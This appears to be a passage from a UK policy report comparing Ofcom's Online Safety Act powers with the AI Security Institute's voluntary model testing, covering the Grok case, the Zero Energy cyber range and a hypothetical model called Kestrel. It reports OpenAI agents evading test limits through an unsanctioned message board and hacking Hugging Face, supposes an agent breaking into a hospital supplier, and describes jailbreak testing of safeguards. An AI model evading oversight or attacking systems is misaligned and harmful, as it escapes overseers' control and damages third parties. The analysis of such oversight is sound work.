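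Ofcom sent X its first legally binding information requests in the week after opening the case, and sent more later. In February and March its researchers also carried out a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) describes the method for a later audit of X and three other platforms, in which researchers use the platform and record how it functions. This kind of audit can establish what a chatbot does for an ordinary user, but it gives no direct view of how the developer trained the model or which safeguards the developer tried and rejected.

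In May Ofcom accepted commitments from X to deal better with illegal hate and terrorist content. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that the commitments did not affect the Grok case.

Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October. It had found that accounts without verified ages could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said the fault arose only under specific conditions and was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. It then stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to children, without making any finding, to concentrate on illegal content. The remaining duties under investigation include protecting people from intimate images shared without consent and from child sexual abuse material, so the case still covers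 the central complaint about Grok.

Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. At the start of December the investigation was still open, and Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision.

### New code measures

While the case continued, Ofcom strengthened its codes of practice, which set out recommended ways for companies to meet their duties. A company that follows the relevant measures counts as complying. It may choose another method, but must then be able to show that it is good enough. New measures can therefore raise the standard for a whole industry without Ofcom winning a case against each company.

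On 9 September 2026 Ofcom told companies they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. On 16 November it set out stronger rules that require sites and apps to take more robust measures against child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

These changes should make it harder to share an image of the kind Grok produced, whichever tool made it. They do less to prevent someone from creating one, because the codes can recommend measures only to services that the Act covers. A standalone image generator outside the Act has no reason to follow the codes, and Ofcom cannot change that by rewriting them until ministers use section 216A.

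### Completed action against an AI service

Ofcom has completed at least one case against an AI service. Itai Tech Ltd ran Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that let users edit a photograph so the person in it appeared naked. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* dates its provisional decision against the company to 17 September 2025. On 20 November Ofcom fined Itai £50,000 for failing to use highly effective age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer an information request. Ofcom made some allowance in the larger fine because Itai had blocked UK users shortly after the investigation opened. The company had also supplied the missing information after the provisional decision.

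The penalty against Itai was useful, but it did not directly address the harm to the people in the photographs, who are the obvious victims of a nudification site. Ofcom penalised Itai for letting children see pornography, which was a simple breach to prove under the Act's duties on pornography providers. There was no general duty that Ofcom could enforce against a standalone tool for making the images.

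Ofcom opened its age-check case against Novi on 15 January 2026, three days after the X investigation, and there was no sign of an outcome by early December.

### Speed and foreign companies

Ofcom can be fairly quick when the breach is simple. It moved from a provisional to a final decision against Itai in about nine weeks. On the day it fined Itai, it also issued provisional decisions against two operators of adult sites, Kick Online Entertainment and 8579 LLC. It fined both in February 2026, with a penalty of £1.35 million for 8579, according to *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement with new fines* (Antoniou, 2026). Whether a site has an effective age check is much easier to establish than whether X took proportionate measures against illegal images, and a company with X's resources can contest every part of the latter question.

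Companies often change their behaviour well before Ofcom reaches a decision. X announced restrictions on Grok within three days of Ofcom opening its investigation, and Itai blocked British users soon after Ofcom began to investigate it. The investigation was not the only pressure on X, which also faced public anger and the prospect of action in other countries. But an investigation does put some pressure on a company, even if a fine is a year or more away.

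That is less reassuring for frontier AI, where a developer may replace a model several times during one investigation. Any eventual finding against X would concern an outdated version of Grok. The early stages can also be slow. In the dispute with Meta, TikTok and X, about eight months passed between the information notices and the High Court's ruling.

The Act lets Ofcom fine a company with no office in the UK, but collecting the money is difficult because courts in other countries do not generally enforce a foreign regulator's penalties. The Independent reported that Ofcom had fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 in 2025. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court to resist its demands. A small company with no British staff or assets may reasonably conclude that it can ignore a fine. Unpaid fines weaken the deterrent, though they do not reduce Ofcom's budget, because Ofcom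 passes the money from fines to the Treasury.

Some companies comply under pressure. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and announced at the same time that the site had introduced age checks. If a company neither pays nor complies, Ofcom would have to rely on the court orders, which apply to payment companies and internet providers that do business in Britain.

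Ofcom could enforce its powers more easily against the leading AI developers than against 4chan, because they have offices and paying customers in the UK. They would probably pay a fine if they failed to overturn it. The greater difficulty is likely to be litigation over what Ofcom may ask of them and how it calculates their revenue.

### Services and the models behind them

So far Ofcom has examined how AI services affect their users, and has looked at models only through those services. In the X case it has tested the Grok account from the outside and questioned the company that runs the social network. In the Itai case it did not need to know how the image generator worked, because the lack of an age check was enough.

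Ofcom's legal powers would allow it to investigate in more depth. An information notice can cover algorithms and tests, an outside expert could examine the model inside a regulated chatbot, and a third-party developer may have to supply information about the model. But Ofcom can use these powers only for its online safety functions. It could ask how readily a model produces child abuse images on a service it regulates, but it would struggle to justify a notice asking whether an unreleased model could escape from its developer's computers.

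Ofcom's remedies have the same limit. Ofcom could order X to restrict Grok for British users of the social network, and xAI could comply without retraining the model or changing what it offers through services outside the Act.

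## How the AI Security Institute tests models without legal powers

AISI can test whether an unreleased model could break into a well-defended network or help someone make a biological weapon, questions Ofcom would struggle to justify asking. It needs the developer's consent, and the developer can release the model whatever AISI finds. This arrangement has produced some of the best public evidence about dangerous capabilities and led companies to fix weaknesses in their safeguards. But it failed for several weeks in autumn 2026, when the White House asked two American developers to hold new models back.

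### From access to release

A pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its release, begins with a negotiation between AISI and the developer. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release. The UK government has since published memoranda of understanding with several of them, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The memoranda are statements of intent with no legal force. OpenAI agreed in its memorandum to share technical information with AISI about capabilities and security risks. Google DeepMind announced a research partnership with AISI in December 2025, on subjects that include monitoring a model's reasoning. AISI and each company privately settle practical terms such as how many days the testers get and what they may publish.

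The access AISI receives depends on what it wants to measure. Testers need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off to find out what it can do, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have carried out the request. Testing the safeguards themselves requires them to be switched on, preferably with an explanation of how they are built. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given AISI unpublished details of its safeguards and a version of its model that would answer harmful requests. A company can provide all this without handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it can run the model on its own computers.

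The AI Security Institute also says it has "privileged access" to how developers build their models. It will probably need more access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators need greater access as models become more sophisticated to help developers find security problems. Under a voluntary system, the companies decide whether evaluators get it.

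AISI studies a wide range of subjects, including how AI might influence people's views, but four kinds of test matter most for a frontier AI law:

- In cyber tests, AISI measures how much a model can help with an attack or carry one out alone. The hardest of these take place on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network built for practising attacks.
- In chemistry and biology, AISI compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also tests how well they help people fix experiments that have gone wrong.
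- For loss of control, AISI looks for abilities a model would need to escape human oversight. Its tasks include simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers.
- In safeguards tests, AISI's experts try to "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to answer requests it should refuse.

AISI has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested, though the safeguards have improved. For some types of malicious request, AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as it had needed for another released six months earlier. Protection varies a good deal between models, so improvement in the best-protected ones is little guide to how well the others are protected.

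Most of these tests measure something easier to test than the actual danger. Producing a pathogen takes more than writing a good protocol, and a simplified self-replication task leaves out obstacles that a model would meet in the real world. A high score is a reason for concern, but it does not show that a model could cause a disaster. A low score is only weakly reassuring, because better tools or more time might have revealed an ability the testers missed.

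AISI gives its findings to the developer, ideally early enough for the company to act on them before release. It also informs ministers, officials and allied governments about new capabilities and risks. It publishes only part of what it learns. A full description of a jailbreak would help people use it, and a developer could train its model to pass a published test. But withholding the rest means that MPs usually cannot tell whether AISI raised a concern that a company then ignored.

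Developers can also restrict what outsiders publish. While questioning Andy Burnham on 30 November, Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's account of how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne did not name the evaluator, but AISI has no legal power to stop a developer from redacting its evidence in the same way.

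The developer then decides whether to release the model. AISI cannot delay the launch or attach conditions to it. If AISI finds a problem, the company can fix it, judge that its other safeguards are sufficient, or release the model anyway.

### Inspect

AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, software it wrote and released free to the public in May 2024. To test a model, a researcher supplies a set of tasks, each with a correct answer or a standard for marking it, and specifies how the model should attempt them. The model might answer a single question or work as an agent that uses software tools over hundreds of steps. Inspect then marks the attempts by comparing them with the correct answers, running a program to check them, or having another model grade them.

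Inspect can confine a model's actions to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that a model attempting a hacking task does not reach real systems. It also keeps a detailed log of each attempt, which researchers often need to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool in the test broke. The same test can run on models from different companies with little alteration, so researchers can compare the results more fairly.

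Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard tool for governments, testing firms and developers. In June 2026 AISI also released its *Engineering Playbook*, which shares more of the software behind its evaluations. These releases let AISI influence how others test models without depending on any one company's goodwill. They do not give AISI access to unreleased models, however, and a developer that runs Inspect on its own models can choose which results to disclose.

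### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI made Zero Energy and other tougher ranges because models had beaten The Last Ones so quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, advised on them, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

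Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for general business, system management and research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies. Unlike its earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find, so a model could succeed only by finding a way in that the designers had not put there.

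AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research area and gave it no further guidance. These were the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In one run, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

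Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a small sample, but if the runs were independent, a model that succeeded less than about three-quarters of the time would be unlikely to produce it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that the range was hard and that the newer models had abilities it lacked.

AISI was careful about what the test did not measure. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main limits:

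- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not describe what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.
- The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- AISI had to turn off one group of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates.
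- The network was small and kept everything on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

The last of these seems the most serious, because the models did not have to show that they could get through the outer defences, which is a large part of a real attack. The absence of defenders matters too, because a security team has many chances to notice an intruder over 15 hours. On the other hand, Zero Energy had no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old equipment, both of which help attackers in ordinary organisations. AISI also thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results,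 and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The test is good evidence that these models can do original work against a hardened network once they have a foothold, but much weaker evidence about whether they could take over a large bank from the outside. It also does not show how OpenAI's models compare with those of its rivals, because AISI has not yet reported results for other companies' models on this range, though AISI expects to test some.

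The timing of AISI's tests on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how little the voluntary system requires. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched it within about a week and rated its cyber capability "Critical" under the company's own risk framework. About two weeks after the launch, AISI published its results and said they supported that rating. AISI and OpenAI therefore agreed that the model had crossed a serious threshold, but this had no consequence under British law, and OpenAI could decide for itself whether the safeguards on the public version were strong enough.

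The testers also had only four days. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took most of a day, so even with several runs going at once, they had little time to investigate a surprising result and try again.

The result did have some effect outside OpenAI. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, told organisations that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks they face. AISI can warn the people who defend networks even when it has no power over the company that built the model. But its warnings may become harder to produce. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". A test that the best models pass every time cannot show how much better the next ones are, except by how quickly and cheaply they pass it, and AISI may not have another five months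 to build a replacement.

### Changes that developers have made

AISI's best-documented influence on developers concerns their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described AISI's tests of the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI said some of these led to engineering fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of the classifiers, the smaller models that screen conversations for dangerous content.

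Anthropic published a similar account the same month. It had let AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attack early versions of the classifiers that guard its Claude models. The testers found several ways around them, including a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic said one finding led it to restructure part of its safeguards, because a narrower fix would have left them open to similar attacks.

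AISI's testing has probably led to many smaller fixes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on the science department's annual report for 2025–26, write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating models before deployment. Outsiders often cannot tell which fixes were due to AISI. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that internal and external testers look for jailbreaks, that it fixes what they find, and that it checks new versions against jailbreaks discovered earlier. AISI takes part in this kind of process, but it should not be credited with all of the improvement.

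In both 2025 cases, AISI's findings helped a company do something it already wanted to do. A jailbreak is embarrassing, and fixing it usually costs little compared with developing a model. Voluntary testing works well under those conditions, but there is less evidence that it works when AISI's findings would cost the developer a lot of money. No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a release because of something AISI found.

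### The argument about assurance

Critics pointed to this weakness in AISI's first year. In April 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading companies had yet to let the institute test their models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research charity, argued that year that voluntary evaluations could not assure the public that a model was safe. Companies controlled what the testers saw and how long they had, and nobody was obliged to act on the results. A model could also pass every test and still cause harm in a setting the tests had not covered.

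AISI answered that it had never offered that kind of assurance. When it set out its approach to evaluations in early 2024, it described its work as a second check on developers' own testing. It said it could not test every model and that developers remained responsible for the safety of what they released. On this view, an imperfect outside test is still much better than none, but certifying models while the science is young would give the public false confidence.

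If nobody can yet certify a model as safe, it is reasonable for AISI to decline to do so. This is a weaker defence of relying on AISI alone, because it does not explain why a developer should be free to refuse a test or ignore a serious finding. Access improved after 2024, and by 2026 AISI was regularly testing major models before release. This improvement lasted as long as the companies, most of them American, and the US government were content with it.

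### The loss of access in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including some abroad. By 25 September Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model to AISI, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

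Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the US was going first "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic seemed to have complied, and OpenAI declined to comment.

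The White House asked the companies to do this and, as far as the reports show, did not order them to. But earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company knew what might happen if it refused. AISI had no comparable threats or incentives.

British ministers negotiated, and on 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), repeated the report, but Reuters had not yet received a response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic.

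Narayan, the AI minister, gave Parliament the government's account the following day (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister said the government had worked with the developers and the US government over the previous few weeks "to retain access" for AISI. These talks had taken place at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. Narayan said AISI was now testing the latest generation of models and named one, Gemini 4 Argon.

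Narayan did not mention the American request, and the word "retain" implied that AISI had never lost anything. Gemini 4 Argon was also an odd example, because Google makes it and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement therefore did not quite establish that AISI had regained what it had lost. A month later, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which settles the matter for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

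Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published, and the White House must have made its request before then. Nobody has published the date of the request or of the decision to withdraw it.

The direct harm was probably small, since Anthropic had not made Mythos 5.1 generally available in Britain. But AISI exists partly to warn the government about abilities that attackers may soon have, and a delay of a few weeks uses up much of that warning time when developers release new models every month or two. Critics of voluntary testing had mostly worried that a company would refuse access for commercial reasons. In this case a foreign government intervened, and AISI lost access to a company that had cooperated with it for years.

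### Advice to the prime minister

AISI also has influence through its advice to ministers, which can draw on years of test results and private conversations with developers. The clearest public example is the four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

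Their main conclusion was that, if development stayed on its current course, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control ...", though they were "highly uncertain". They also warned that current safety techniques had significant limitations. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as writing that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

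Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day and used it to support the call for international guardrails. The prime minister went somewhat further than the letter when he told them that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed those words to AISI, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own comment on the letter, made between two quotations from it. The difference matters because a claim sounds more authoritative when it seems to come from the people who test the models.

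Even so, the letter shows that AISI can affect policy at the highest level. Burnham credited AISI, along with conversations with developers and other leaders, for the decision to speak out, and called it "a global asset". Burnham also suggested that the independent experts in the proposed compact could work inside developers' laboratories, which would give them much deeper access than a few days with a model before launch.

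AISI has other routes into government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister. In October Narayan said that AISI was working with the NCSC and the department that oversees Ofcom to help plan how the government would respond if AI agents caused serious harm.

This closeness to ministers helps AISI get their attention, but it doesn't entitle the public to see the same advice. Burnham chose to publish the letter, but AISI has no statutory duty to report to Parliament, so a prime minister who found its next warning inconvenient could try to keep it private.

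## What each body can do about one new model, and what neither can

Suppose a Californian company trains a frontier model called Kestrel, uses it for internal research, and later sells it in the UK. Kestrel and the company are invented. The company has a London office and a memorandum of understanding with AISI, but it has not offered a consumer product in the UK before.

| Stage | Ofcom | AISI, with the company's consent | What neither can compel |
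|---|---|---|---|
| Training in California | No power | Learn about the training and test early versions | Notice that training has begun, or a pause |
| Use inside the company | No power | Test the model and study how staff use it | Secure containment, or limits on the model's tasks |
| Testing before release | No power over a model that is not yet part of a regulated service | Test capabilities and safeguards | Access to the model, or action on the findings |
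| Release as a chatbot with web search | Demand information and tests, order changes for UK users, impose fines, ask a court to block the service | Test the public version's safeguards and suggest fixes | A delay to the launch |
| Release through a developer interface | Act against regulated services that use Kestrel, and demand information from its developer | Test the safeguards that business customers receive | Checks on who the customers are |
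| Incident with an autonomous agent | No general power | Study the agent's logs and help to explain the failure | A report from the developer |
| Publication of the weights | Act against regulated sites that host illegal material | Download and test the model, for which it needs no consent | Withdrawal of the copies |

### Before the public can use Kestrel

The Online Safety Act regulates services, so Ofcom has no power over Kestrel while the company is training it. The Information Commissioner might be able to investigate the use of British people's personal data, as it is doing with Grok, but not whether the model is becoming dangerous.

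*UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed at Labour's 2026 conference that the UK had effectively banned superintelligence. Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that existing copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Narayan therefore saw no point in a bill "for the sake of doing a bill".

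The copyright argument has some merit, because British law has no general exception that lets a company copy protected works to train a commercial model. But a developer could buy licences for the works or train the model in California, as Kestrel's developer did. Copyright owners would also have to enforce this supposed ban by suing, and because they would mostly want payment, any safety benefit would be incidental.

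Once Kestrel works, the company's engineers may use it for months before the company sells it. The Online Safety Act exempts a business's internal tools, so Ofcom still has no role. AISI can test the model at this stage if the company lets it. Burnham's idea of putting independent experts inside the laboratories would help most at this point, because a few days of testing before launch cannot show how a company has been using its model all year.

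An unreleased model can harm people outside the company. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Kestrel's developer would have no duty to tell AISI or Ofcom about such an incident. This stage seems to me the most worrying, because outsiders could be harmed before they had heard of the model.

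When the company is ready to launch, it can decline AISI's offer to test the model. Ministers have been fairly open about the lack of an approval process. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which British regulators could block an AI system if they found significant risks in its design. According to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan named the conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and said that most other regimes assessed compliance after release.

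The example does not help much with Kestrel. Those conditions apply to organisations that let software make significant decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan. They might stop a bank from using Kestrel in a particular way, but they would not stop the developer from releasing it. Narayan's broader defence was that AISI works with developers before release and regulators enforce the law afterwards. That describes the system accurately but leaves out what happens when a developer does not want to work with AISI.

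In early December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also called for testing before release to become the norm, Constantin reported. Under a norm, the company would still decide whether to have its model tested.

### After release

Kestrel's chatbot can search the web, so it is a search service under the Online Safety Act. The company still does not need Ofcom's approval to launch it. Ofcom calls its regulation technology-neutral and says the companies it regulates can generally deploy AI "without needing our permission".

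From launch, Ofcom could use all its powers, but they would cover only some of the dangers AISI tests for. If Kestrel helped fraudsters write convincing scams, Ofcom would have a fairly clear basis for action, since fraud is a priority offence. Terrorism is one too, which might cover some help with biological weapons. But computer hacking is not on the list of priority offences that Parliament passed in 2023, so Ofcom would find it hard to act against the company merely because Kestrel was extremely good at breaking into networks, even if AISI had just published a test showing that it was.

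The company also sells access to Kestrel through a developer interface, which lets other businesses build the model into their products. Suppose a British start-up uses it to make a companion app. If the app falls under the Act, the duties fall on the start-up, and Ofcom can order only the start-up to make changes.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises this kind of arrangement. The committee of MPs and peers found that powerful developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses often have fewer resources and are worse placed to identify risks. The start-up cannot retrain Kestrel and may not know how the developer tested it. Making the start-up responsible still has some use, because it could add its own filters or choose another model, but the developer could fix a dangerous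 weakness for every customer at once.

Ministers might be able to change this with regulations under section 216A. The section defines an AI service broadly enough that it may include the developer interface. Even then, the regulations would have to concern illegal content or priority offences.

Suppose a customer asks an agent running on Kestrel to collect prices from suppliers, and the agent breaks into the computers of a firm that serves several hospitals. AISI could help explain what went wrong if the developer shared the agent's logs. Ofcom would have no general power to investigate. It would hear about the attack if the victim were a telecoms company, because telecoms companies must report serious security breaches to it.

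The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would mainly improve reporting by victims. According to the Prime Minister's Office, serious attacks would have to be reported to the authorities within 24 hours, and the rules would cover data centres and managed IT providers as well as essential services such as health and energy. The developer of a model used in an attack would have no duty to report the attack unless it also ran a service covered by the rules. A hospital could therefore report a break-in without knowing that Kestrel was involved, while Kestrel's developer had the logs and did not report it.

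Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed a partial remedy in February 2026. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records his amendment, which would have required organisations to state in incident reports whether an autonomous or adaptive system had failed in a way not previously seen in that sector. The amendment also covered near misses. This information would have been useful to AISI, but it would still have come from the organisations the bill regulates, and investigators need the developer's own account to learn whether the same agent has misbehaved elsewhere.

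Victims' reports can at least show that a problem is growing. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript Byrne published. Such figures do not separate attacks by criminals using AI from attacks by AI agents acting without instructions, and ministers would probably want different rules for each.

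Finally, the company publishes Kestrel's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. This is the only stage at which AISI can test the model without the developer's cooperation, because it can download the weights like anyone else. But its tests would come too late to affect the decision to publish. AISI could report what the model can do, but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

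Ofcom could still act against a chatbot built on Kestrel if the chatbot fell under the Act. It might also act against a regulated site that hosted a version adapted to make child abuse images, now that such tools are illegal. Publishing a general-purpose model breaks neither the Act nor the ban on those tools. It would make little practical difference whether Kestrel came from California or China. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that developers in China increasingly release open-weight models, which it describes as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

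### The Committee's ten gaps

The Committee's inquiry began on 13 October 2026 with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained that they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later. Most of the ten gaps it lists would affect Kestrel:

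| Gap | What exists already |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | The Online Safety Act defines illegal content. No law sets a limit on a model's capabilities. |
| Statutory powers for model access | Ofcom can demand tests of regulated services. AISI relies on consent. |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Ofcom can require an expert's report on a regulated service. AISI can check what a company chooses to show it. |
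| Controls on training, internal use and containment | No controls aimed at AI safety |
| Safety evidence before release | Regulated services must assess their own risks, without needing anyone's approval. |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The cyber security bill would cover attacks on certain organisations. |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Ofcom can order changes to a regulated service, or ask a court to restrict it. |
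| Safeguards for irreversible release | No controls aimed at AI safety |
| Liability and redress | Victims can sue under the general law. Ofcom does not settle individual complaints. |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employment law protects some workers in Britain, but many staff of the leading developers work abroad. |

Ofcom's powers partly fill the gaps on access, verification, safety evidence and halting deployment, but only for services and harms covered by the Online Safety Act. Voluntary testing by AISI helps with access and verification when companies cooperate. The two bodies can do least about internal use and irreversible release, where a dangerous model need not reach anyone through a regulated service.

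The Committee recommends filling all ten gaps. Of the powers it recommends, the three that would most change AISI's position are a legal right of access to models, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. In the summary of their report, the MPs do not name a body to hold any of these powers, but they write that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

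That principle seems to favour ministers making decisions on AISI's advice, but it is also compatible with an independent regulator applying thresholds set by ministers, which is closer to how Ofcom works. The MPs call AISI's work invaluable, credit it to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and say that both must be protected and strengthened. Doing so may be difficult if somebody also has the power to compel the same companies. A developer might share less with AISI's researchers if it expected them to use the information to stop a launch.

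The Committee does not think that these powers would be enough by themselves. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once:

- targeted laws and regulation for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

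A general duty to prevent harm could apply to Kestrel from training onwards, whatever service people later used it in. The enforcer would need considerable technical judgement to decide whether a company had done enough to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened. The Online Safety Act's duties are already hard to enforce when the harm is visible, as the Grok case shows.

The MPs also concede to sceptics of national legislation that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions on selling Kestrel in Britain, but inspecting the computers in California on which the company uses the model would be much harder.

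The government did not appear to have published a formal reply by early December, and would normally have two months to do so. Burnham's four proposed guardrails overlap with the report. They include rapid incident reporting and independent checks on developers. Liam Byrne told the prime minister that they echoed many of the Committee's principles. But Burnham offered them as a basis for an international agreement and did not propose a domestic power to enforce them. None was equivalent to a power to halt deployment, although the first is that people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong.

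The government has been more willing to provide money than powers. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much would go to AISI. Then, on 6 December, Reynolds in effect rejected compulsory testing, one of the main ways to fill the gaps in access and safety evidence.

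### Subjects on which both bodies work

AISI and Ofcom both work on child abuse imagery and fraud, AISI by testing models and Ofcom by supervising services. AISI might discover before launch that a simple trick makes Kestrel produce child abuse images, while Ofcom might learn of the problem months later from images on a social network.

Testing whether a model can create child sexual abuse material is awkward, because a successful test may produce an illegal image. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised developers and child protection organisations run such tests under safeguards. Narayan also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers had singled out this ability as an area where developers would face distinct criminal liability. It is one of the few areas where the government has been willing to legislate on what an AI tool can do, as well as how people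 use it.

Both bodies have also studied AI companions. Ofcom published a discussion paper and supporting research, *Artificial Intimacy* (Ofcom, 2026), on 24 November. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (Ofcom, 2026), the accompanying announcement, put use among adults at about two-thirds and found that both children and adults turned to chatbots for companionship. A year earlier, in its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI had asked more narrowly about emotional support and social interaction. Of the roughly 2,000 people it surveyed in the UK, a third had used AI for these purposes in the previous year, and 4% did so every day.

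These figures are not directly comparable, because the eight in ten children include those who only use a chatbot for homework. AISI also looked at what happened when a companion service stopped working, and found that some users posted in a forum about feeling anxious or depressed and sleeping badly. The posts suggest that some people's attachment is strong enough to matter, but they are weak evidence of how common dependence is, because people who post in a forum for companion users are likely to be unusually attached to them.

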